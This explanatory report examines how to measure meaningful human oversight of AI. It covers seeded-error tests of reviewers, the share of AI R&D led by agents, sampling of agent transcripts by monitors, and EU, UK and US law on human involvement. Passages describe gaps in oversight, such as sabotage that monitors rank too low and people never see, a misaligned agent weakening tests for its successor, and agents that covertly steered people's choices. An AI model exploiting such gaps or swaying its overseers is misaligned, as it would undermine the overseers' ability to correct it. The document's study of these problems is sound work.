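A software fault once accidentally created something like a seeded-error test. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The program scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that some data had reached the program incorrectly, often as zeros, so staff had seen the wrong score in some cases.

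*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the program flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of the mistaken flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second, which suggests the hotline staff were right to investigate.

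De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several likely reasons: staff heard the call themselves, could still look up the family's correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had much less independent information about whether a command was safe, so the two results are compatible.

The staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. Anyone who read the file and gave the score little weight would have made the same corrections. But the staff did not ignore the program altogether, because the investigation rate for the highest-risk cases rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. The errors were also often small, and a "wrong" score here means one that differs from the score the program should have displayed, not one that misstates the actual danger to a child.

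*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with more robust statistics, found a slight automation bias when staff needed a supervisor's approval, although staff still overrode appropriately in most cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If so, a test that planted only mid-range scores would make such workers look more independent than they are.

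### When planted errors mislead

A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows this in an experiment that used AI models as reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and for each error it let through.

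The reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors in which a figure was copied from another company, which left the same number in the brief twice. For other kinds of error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period, it caught between 44% and 67%. A tester could therefore report a catch rate of 44% or 89% for the same reviewer, depending on which kind of error they planted. If AI companies had to publish catch rates for the staff who check their agents, the rates would be comparable only if the planted errors were equally hard to find.

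The reviewer's expectations mattered even more. When the model knew that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, though the real rate was still about 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Its catch rate fell from 100% to about 25%. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. The model was following a calculation set out in its instructions, and Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. But the low-prevalence effect suggests that people also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing.

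Planting errors can change those expectations. If the claims agent is wrong 1% of the time, adding 40 wrong recommendations to 1,000 real ones makes errors almost five times as common. The clerk would probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than he normally does. The insurer could reduce this effect by planting a few errors a month and adding up the results, but it would wait longer for an answer.

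An organisation might welcome the extra alertness. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with two people screening each image. An insurer that wants to catch more errors, rather than measure how many it catches, might do better to hire a second clerk.

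Realistic errors are hard to invent, so an organisation could reuse errors the agent has made before. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest replaying near misses as well as planting invented failures. Experts with plenty of time would first establish the right answer for each old case, and the organisation would then measure how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload. However, an organisation knows only about the past errors that somebody noticed, and those were probably easier to spot than the rest.

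Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. A clerk might notice that planted claims always arrive on a Monday, or that the claimants have no earlier correspondence, and then catch every planted error while approving everything else unread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping the test items secret and changing them regularly. An organisation can also ask reviewers afterwards how they recognised a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine security officers whether a noise or a short delay revealed projected images, and all nine said no.

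To test whether its classifier had improved in general, Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research keep a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the first set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks in the second set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A reviewer who had only memorised the first set would not have improved on the second. An insurer retraining its clerks could likewise test them on a second set of planted errors that the trainers have never seen.

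A planted error can also do harm if it gets out of the test. A planted denial on a real claim could leave a family without its payment, whereas the guns in projected images do not exist and Anthropic changed only the words on a screen. The insurer could use copies of closed claims and keep them out of its payment and letter systems. It should also keep a separate list of the planted items, so that they don't end up in its accounts or in the data it uses to improve the agent.

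An organisation can plant errors in the information a reviewer receives as well as in the AI's recommendation. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

### Other tests of a reviewer

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* combines seeded errors with other indicators of oversight, including median review time relative to the time available, how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's, and how quickly someone can stop the system in a drill. One of the most useful is the unaided catch rate, the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds without seeing the AI's verdict. If the clerk catches 80% of planted errors alone but 30% when he sees the agent's recommendation, he has the skill to find them,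 and the insurer should look at how it presents the recommendations. If he catches 30% either way, he probably needs training or more time.

The paper also proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which measures whether a reviewer tends to miss the same things that the AI gets wrong:

miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's failures are independent of the AI's. A higher ratio means the two share blind spots, so the catch rate on planted errors overstates how well the reviewer catches real ones. The independent errors have to come from a source other than the claims agent, such as a person or an unrelated model, because errors the claims agent invents could reflect the same blind spots as its real mistakes.

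The clerk missed 28 of the 40 planted errors, or 70%. Suppose a specialist then re-examines a sample of claims and finds that the clerk missed 90% of the agent's own errors. The ratio of the two miss rates is only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, but the clerk catches 10% of real errors instead of the 30% that the planted errors suggested. His 30 correct reversals then imply that the agent made about 300 errors, not 100. An auditor should report both miss rates along with the ratio, and calculate them separately for each type of error if there are enough cases.

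A similar calculation is possible for two checks on the same items. In Anthropic's experiment, if the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have been missed by both. The actual number was 110, or 1.1 times as many. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, where a second check is most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

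*Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that people's ratios will be higher when they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. It reports no experiment of its own and cites only indirect evidence for this prediction.

Reid and colleagues suggest another test, which uses no planted errors. The organisation picks some completed workflows and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have stepped in. It then measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, how confident the reviewers were, and which transfers of work between agents they missed.

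The insurer could ask the clerk about ten claims he approved the day before. If he has only each claimant's name, the test shows whether he read the file and remembers it. If he has the full log, the test shows whether he can follow the agent's work at all, which he would need to do to catch a mistake in it.

Reconstruction could show that a clerk approved claims without reading them, even if the agent made no errors in that batch. But it cannot replace a catch rate, because a reviewer may follow every step of an agent's work and still not notice that one is wrong, much like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who misread their own test results.

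## How much of AI companies' own research do people still decide?

Leading AI companies use agents to do much of the research and development behind their next models. If this went far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that full autonomy hasn't been reached and isn't inevitable.

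The share of decisions made by people is harder to measure at a research company than in the insurer example, because the company does thousands of different tasks while the clerk makes one kind of decision 1,000 times. Companies publish several figures that measure different things, but people often quote them interchangeably. Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these figures. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI R&D to agents, which it splits into execution, review and decision-making.

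| What is measured | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 90% of code merged (November 2026) |
| Work led by AI | 26% of AI R&D (August 2026) |
| AI activity reviewed by people | About 0.0001% of agent transcripts or less |
| High-level decisions made by people | No figure given |

The first three figures could describe a company where people make every important decision, or one where they approve whatever the agents propose.

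### Code and working time

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that AI wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, so the share written by people has at least halved since then. Their share can halve even if they write as much code as before. For example, if people write 20,000 of 100,000 lines one month and 20,000 of 200,000 a few months later, their share falls from 20% to 10%.

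Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (cited in Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). If each line counted as a decision, the human share of decisions would be 100% under the final-say rule, because engineers approve everything, and might be as low as 25% under the proposer rule. But lines are a poor unit, since one decision about a program's design can produce thousands of them.

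OpenAI measures working time, and Pistillo and colleagues report that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. Agents therefore supplied about 85% of the total, but this does not show how much people decided. A manager with six employees also supplies only about 15% of the team's working time, and may still make all its main decisions.

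OpenAI also reports how often its agents succeed at different kinds of research task, according to Pistillo and colleagues. These success rates don't measure the share of decisions people made either. They could fall if staff gained confidence and began delegating harder tasks, and an agent could complete every task it received without having chosen any of them.

Faster coding puts pressure on people to give up other parts of the work. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a project needs 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of review. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, 20 of them (71%) spent on review. Even instant coding would save only 8 more hours, while handing review to AI could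 save up to 20. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing over review for this reason, and eventually decision-making too.

### A scale for who leads the work

The six-level automation scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that the US government's database of occupations described AI researchers' work too vaguely to track automation. The group listed more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current AI automated each one. Anthropic and Apollo Research call the levels AL0 to AL5.

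| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Assists by speeding up or improving parts of the task | Do most of the driving and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and put the pieces together |
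| AL4 | Leads by doing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's researchers rated the tasks themselves and call the ratings "quite subjective". In September, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people and software oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and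 a separate Claude model assigned its automation level.

By these ratings, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work in August 2026. It led 26%, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously. So at least 64% of the work was at AL3, where people still make the decisions. In the work that AI led, people made the initial request and approved the output, but the agent probably made most of the decisions in between. The 26% is a share of the work, not of the decisions, because the scale gives one rating to a whole kind of task. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions instead credited individual decisions to the user or the agent.

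The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If a quarter of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of it to AL4. An average level, or the share of work at each level, would show whether that happened.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. If the 378 most detailed categories had equal weight, 26% would be about 98 of them, and choosing the next experiment could count as much as tidying a chart. Epoch AI split tasks further when it expected AI to automate their parts at very different times. That makes the list better for tracking automation, but it also makes the number of tasks in an area a poor guide to the area's importance.

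As in the session study, a Claude model rated Claude's own role. Anthropic could check the ratings by taking a random sample of the tasks and asking the researchers who did them to give their own ratings without seeing Claude's.

### One transcript in a million

Pistillo and colleagues calculate the share of agent activity that people review from three numbers Anthropic has published:

- AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look.
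- The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week.
- People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total.

People review at most about one transcript in a million on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, counting only reviews that begin with a flag from a safety monitor. The figure excludes researchers reading an agent's results and engineers checking its code. Pistillo and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of all agent activity that people review, which is too broad. Elsewhere they refer more precisely to "dedicated human safety review".

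They also infer from OpenAI's reports that 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' runs went to people for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the companies may divide work into runs differently, and their monitors may have different thresholds for involving a person.

Reviewing 50 transcripts chosen by a monitor can catch far more sabotage than reviewing 50 at random, but it misses any sabotage the monitor ranks too low. Suppose that 100 of 50 million transcripts a week contain sabotage. People reviewing 50 random transcripts a week would find one about every 10,000 weeks, or 190 years. If a monitor ranked 50 of the 100 at the top of its list, people would find all 50 in the first week. But they would never see the other 50, and nothing in their results would suggest that those existed.

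Random review gives every transcript the same chance of selection, so it can estimate how much the monitor misses, but it needs a large sample. If people read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found no sabotage, the 95% upper limit on the share of transcripts containing sabotage would be about 0.12%, which could still mean nearly 58,000 cases a week. To both catch sabotage and estimate how much it misses, a company would need to review some transcripts flagged by the monitor and some chosen at random.

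Reviewing only a tiny share of agents' work isn't always a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to read it all to trust the mathematics. But the check would not have revealed whether an agent did something harmful along the way.

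### Testing the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring end-to-end detection efficacy as an alternative to counting reviewed transcripts. Testers would plant flaws, such as a security hole hidden in a code change, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors in a similar way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

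The measure seems to count a planted flaw as caught if a monitor flags it, even if no person looks at it. At Anthropic, only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. A company with perfect monitors and no human reviewers would then get a perfect score. To measure the human part, a company would have to report separately how many flaws people caught that monitors had missed, and how many of the flagged flaws people recognised.

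Their other measure of review is the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a count of reviewed flags would have made oversight seem better than it was.

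Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in this time as a warning. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. But Anthropic's monitors already flag 100,000 transcripts a week, and most never go to a person. The warning would work better if it were based only on the flags that a company intends people to review. Staff could also probably review more than the usual 50 a week in an emergency.

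### Choosing a direction and giving permission

Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of agents). They find that companies have handed over less of the decision-making to AI than of the execution or review. Senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make the go/no-go decisions.

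The human share of direction-setting is less clear. In a recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company described direction-setting as "the only meaningful role a human played". Pistillo and colleagues count the choice of experiments as part of direction-setting, so by their definition the agents had taken over some of that role too. Two analysts who agree on everything that happened in the project could therefore report different human shares of its direction, depending on the definition they use.

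They propose five measures of decision-making:

| Kind of decision | Measure | What a company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Direction-setting | Automation level | The level for each kind of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Direction-setting | Resources | The computing power agents can assign to experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
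| Authorisation | Reserved decisions | A list of the go/no-go decisions that only people may make |
| Authorisation | Human judgement | The share of planted, flawed proposals that people override |
| Authorisation | Failures of limits | Every known case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

An overall figure can hide lines of research led entirely by AI, which is the reason for singling them out. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 tasks could be spread evenly, with people closely involved in every line, or AI could lead every task in two lines and six tasks across the other eight. AI's overall share is 26% in both cases, but only in the second could AI improve something from start to finish with people merely supervising.

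The resources measure comes closest to a weighted decision share. If agents could assign 30% of the computing power for experiments without asking, people would formally control the other 70%. Their actual control would depend on whether they ever turned down an agent's request.

Companies could easily publish a list of the decisions they reserve for people, but they have been vague about them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic told investors in November it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not name the decisions. Epoch AI's task list includes whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could therefore report a level for every task on the list and still leave out some of the decisions that matter most for safety.

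Even when a decision is reserved for a person, they may not make it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents swayed them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Planting flawed proposals would test managers' independence directly, but a company makes few go/no-go decisions, so the results would be imprecise. If managers rejected eight of ten flawed proposals, the 95% confidence interval for their rejection rate would run from about 44% to 97%. Managers might also soon recognise the tests, since a proposal for a major training run rarely arrives without months of discussion.

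### Why companies keep people in charge, and who can check

The companies keep people in charge mainly because they cannot yet be sure their models are aligned, meaning that the models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), cites this uncertainty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic has also warned that misalignment could compound as models build their successors. For example, a misaligned agent might weaken the tests meant to detect the same fault in the next model. OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control of research they no longer understand. Approval from someone who cannot follow the research would do little to address these risks, so oversight needs people who can recognise a bad proposal.

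Outsiders cannot easily compare companies, because each chooses its own measures and decides when to publish them. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a common reporting standard, with independent checks. A California state agency has recommended mandatory reporting of measures similar to Anthropic's automation levels. Others have proposed tracking how researchers divide their time, what share of R&D spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' controls.

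Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, but the public may still not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also meant to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

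## What does the law count as real human involvement?

In several countries, people have extra legal rights when software makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing them a loan or a job, and no human is really involved. A company that uses an AI agent to make such decisions may therefore have to prove that a person took part, and its logs could be part of the evidence. These laws don't cover most of a coding agent's decisions, but they may cover decisions made by an agent that handles claims.

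### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The rule works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody complains.

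*Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's national privacy regulators (the Article 29 Working Party), says that a decision has a legal effect if it affects someone's rights under a contract. Denying an insurance claim would probably qualify, so whether Article 22 covers the insurer depends mainly on what the clerk does.

According to the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's results without actually influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

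The insurer would therefore have to show that the clerk was free to reverse the agent, understood claims, had the whole file and used it. His 30 reversals show that he had some influence, but they are weak evidence that he influenced the other 970 claims. Read literally, the phrase about actual influence would also count against an expert who checked every claim and agreed with the agent each time. The guidelines' example supports a fairer reading, in which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account.

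If the clerk failed this test, the insurer could still argue that automation was necessary for the contract. It would have to show that no less intrusive method would work. Claimants could also demand human intervention and contest the result.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

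In case C-634/21, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding is what made the score a decision. The court also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank usually couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

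An auditor could calculate a similar figure from an approval log. The insurer's clerk upheld 190 of the agent's 200 recommended denials, or 95%. The court gave no threshold, so it is unclear whether 95% counts as "almost all". Like any override rate, the figure does not show whether the clerk checked the recommendations. In its judgment, the court did not discuss how carefully bank staff considered each application.

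The ruling may not extend to an insurer that runs its own agent. The court stressed that three parties were involved, and an insurer running its own agent would have the information needed to explain a denial. The ruling is more relevant to an insurer that buys recommendations from another company. In the recruitment example from *Transparency as Answerability*, Article 22 could apply even without this ruling, because the tool alone rejected most of the applicants.

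### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Claims on home insurance are not on the list, so the insurer's agent would probably fall outside these rules. Three articles bear on human involvement:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
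- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- **Article 26** requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

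A deployer would have to show whom it put in charge, how it trained them, what they could change and that it kept the logs, but not how many errors they caught. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since explaining the bias to students only partly helped in Skitka's experiment.

Article 12 does not generally require a log to show who reviewed an output or what they read. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A bank's log of its credit-scoring system could therefore comply with Article 12 without containing any evidence of human review.

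None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers units of the same model sold later, so a company that sold one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting these requirements. For some regulated products, the European Commission can also limit how Articles 12 and 14 apply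 where other EU law gives equal protection.

Companies already have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, the law has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the new rules began on 5 February 2026.

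Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. In Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the UK regulator describes the law as having moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The insurer could let its agent decide most claims alone if it told claimants and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

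This might be a better use of the clerk's time. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a denial. If the same share of the 200 people the agent denied asked for a review, the clerk would have 10 cases to study instead of 1,000 to approve. But nobody would look at the other 190 denials, or at the claims of people who were underpaid and didn't realise it.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are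 not enough. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

Designing a system or merely entering its data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The insurer could not count the manager who wrote its policy as human involvement, even though that manager had a large effect on the results. However, when a system automatically applies a simple rule set by a person, the ICO does not treat the result as the system's decision. If the manager ruled out all claims made more than two years after the damage, a program that rejected them would only be applying the manager's decision. Judging whether a leak was slow requires evaluation, so that decision would be the agent's.

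The ICO's guidance is not final. According to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stays available until the ICO finishes the update, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

UK intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A clerk who approved every recommendation without reading it would meet this test, because he had the opportunity to reject each one.

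### A patchwork in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The most detailed definition of human involvement is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A reviewer who read only the agent's recommendation would fail the second condition.

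If the technology is covered, the business must notify people before using it for a significant decision, explain how it works on request and usually let them opt out. In many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. An earlier draft also listed insurance, and covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. That draft was closer to the SCHUFA ruling. Under the final version, genuine human review exempts a system even if its score strongly influences the decision.

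Other rules already apply to particular industries. Since 2025, a California health insurance law has allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to decide that treatment is not medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer would struggle to show that its doctors had considered these if they spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, as Cigna's doctors did according to the company's internal documents.

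California's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so adding a reviewer does not exempt an employer from them. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

New York City requires a bias audit of some hiring tools, depending on how much weight their output carries. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Under the second condition, a tool would be covered if its score had 40% of the weight and two other criteria had 30% each, but not if its score had 30% and the others had 35% each. To show that a tool isn't covered, an employer would have to show how it combined the criteria, because a human signature at the end would not be enough.

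### Common requirements, but no minimum share

The main tests overlap heavily:

| Requirement | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | California privacy rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion to alter it | Can make or change it | Can override or disregard the output |
| Competence | Competent to change it | Understands the system's logic and limits | Can interpret and use the output | Has the necessary competence and training |
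| Information | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors | Output and other relevant information | Means to interpret the output |
| Consideration | More than a token gesture | Active review of every decision | Reviews and analyses the information | Can monitor the system and stay aware of automation bias |

None of these texts sets a minimum human share of decisions or a minimum override rate. The closest is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Even then, both people could approve the match without properly checking it.

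A company therefore cannot prove compliance by reporting that people made 70% of the decisions, and a 3% override rate does not prove a breach. Averages are especially unsuited to the ICO's draft guidance, which applies to each decision separately. If the clerk studied 900 claims and clicked through another 100, the insurer could truthfully report that he had reviewed 90% of them, but the other 100 claimants would still have received solely automated decisions.

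Log-based measures are more useful as a reason to investigate. In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, warning that their decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). Reviewers can therefore defend a low override rate with other evidence that they checked the outputs.

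A log could nearly settle a case against a company if it showed, for instance, that the clerk never opened the file, had no permission to reverse the agent, or approved a denial after the letter had gone out. It is harder to prove that the clerk genuinely considered a claim. Reasons written at the time would help, and so would a high catch rate on planted errors, although that shows how the clerk usually works and not whether he considered a particular claim. Missing evidence is likely to hurt the company, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they complied.

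### Do human-oversight rules make things worse?

These rules assume that a suitable person with enough information can oversee a machine. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff be able to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, citing research in which people followed bad algorithmic advice and overrode good advice.

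Green also argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a human has the final say. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output, even if that employee had little control. The insurer could similarly blame its clerk for an underpayment, although the agent chose the evidence and the company decided how many claims he had to get through.

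Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The evidence on how well people catch errors is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Reviewers with good ways to check, such as Allegheny County's hotline staff and Stanford's law students, caught many errors, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. This is a stronger argument for Green's demand that organisations test each form of oversight before relying on it than for giving up on human reviewers.

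Other scholars defend human involvement on different grounds. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people can have roles besides correcting errors, such as treating those affected with dignity, giving reasons or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role a person should play, because a reviewer suited to one may be useless in another. For example, a reviewer who misses many errors might still give a claimant a proper hearing. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes safeguards such as collective decisions and term limits.

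Green's alternative has drawbacks too. Requiring public approval could delay useful systems, and a private insurer has no obvious electorate to give that approval. A family whose claim was wrongly denied would also still have no one to hear their case, so an organisation might need both institutional review and a human appeal.

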